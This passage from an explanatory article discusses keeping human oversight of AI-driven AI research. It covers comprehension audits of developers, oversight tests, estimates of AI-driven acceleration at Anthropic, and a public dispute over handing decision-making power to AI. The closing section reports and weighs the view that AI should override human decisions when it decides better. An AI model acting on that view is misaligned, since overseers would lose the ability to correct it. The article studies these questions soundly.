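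Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test possible solutions. Researchers could use questions that only experts can judge, then see which methods help non-experts reach the experts' answers. They could also give agents the records of a finished research project too recent to be in their training data, and compare the agents' conclusions with the known results. Or one team could hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with the agents' help. Like other tests of oversight, though, these all depend on questions that somebody can answer.

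### Requiring people to understand the work

A third answer is to slow the handover so that people still understand what the machines have done. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a kind of oral examination for AI developers. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it at short notice. The developers could use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. Together, they would have to explain the design, how the software behaves, why they made each important choice and how they reached their conclusions.

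If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they understood it. Repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release anything and force the company to withdraw affected releases. Failing would not count against individual employees, so they would have less reason to bluff.

Auditors would not need to examine everything to detect a general loss of understanding. If people would fail on a share *f* of the work, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

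1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work is poorly understood, 17 random audits would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure. If the share were only 5 per cent, it would take 90 audits for the same chance. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread problem but could easily miss one crucial experiment that nobody understood. Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors choose work that seems especially important or risky.

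They support the proposal with data on how people review code in public AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by about 64 per cent for code with signs of AI use and by 54 per cent for other code. The decline is what one would expect if reviewers had much more code to read and little more time, but it does not prove that they understood less, and company projects may differ from public ones.

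Nobody has tried comprehension audits in a real company. Staff might cram before an audit, and auditors who depend on a company for money or access might be reluctant to fail it. By design, staff would not have to explain a model's internal workings, because nobody fully understands why large AI models behave as they do. A team could therefore pass without knowing that its system gives a gene the wrong weight. People can also understand an experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

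Applying the rule strictly would also sacrifice some of the expected benefits of machine repair. If the best repair for a fault depended on an argument that no person could follow, the developer could not use it until somebody found a simpler explanation. Some faults would therefore go unrepaired, though that may be acceptable.

### How far the handover has gone

AI companies have already handed much of their routine work to AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Anthropic's own figures for August 2026, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The person doesn't have to understand the work in detail. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that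 he barely looks at raw code any more.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not a cause.

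The estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier rate when METR's analysis includes other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". So the full handover envisaged in the argument has not happened.

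The public cannot check all of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as the oncologist has to trust a second system. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR reached a conclusion about it. That check matters because the plan requires alignment research to keep pace, and a general acceleration doesn't show that it is.

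The acceleration has also reached the threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress that Anthropic set in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current models.

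### The dispute over decision-making power

Later that month, AI leaders argued publicly about a much larger handover. Axios reported in "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will" (November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both publicly supported keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

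Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI" (November 2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

A serious argument for letting AI make some decisions is that if a system decides better than people, a human veto will sometimes replace a good decision with a bad one. This happened when the physicists' subtly wrong solutions at first took precedence over GPT-6 Astra's correct ones. The argument against it is that people who can't tell whether a system is deciding well can't tell when to take back the power to decide. They may also disagree about what a good decision would be, and greater intelligence does not give a machine the right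 to settle that for them.

Amodei's distinction is useful because a car's errors are usually obvious and another driver can take over, while nobody can rerun ten years of government to see whether different decisions would have been better. Some decisions are hard to classify this way. For example, deciding whether the next AI system is safe to release is a task inside a company, but a wrong answer could affect everyone. The company could require a person to approve every release, but if that person cannot follow the evidence, they will not know when to refuse.
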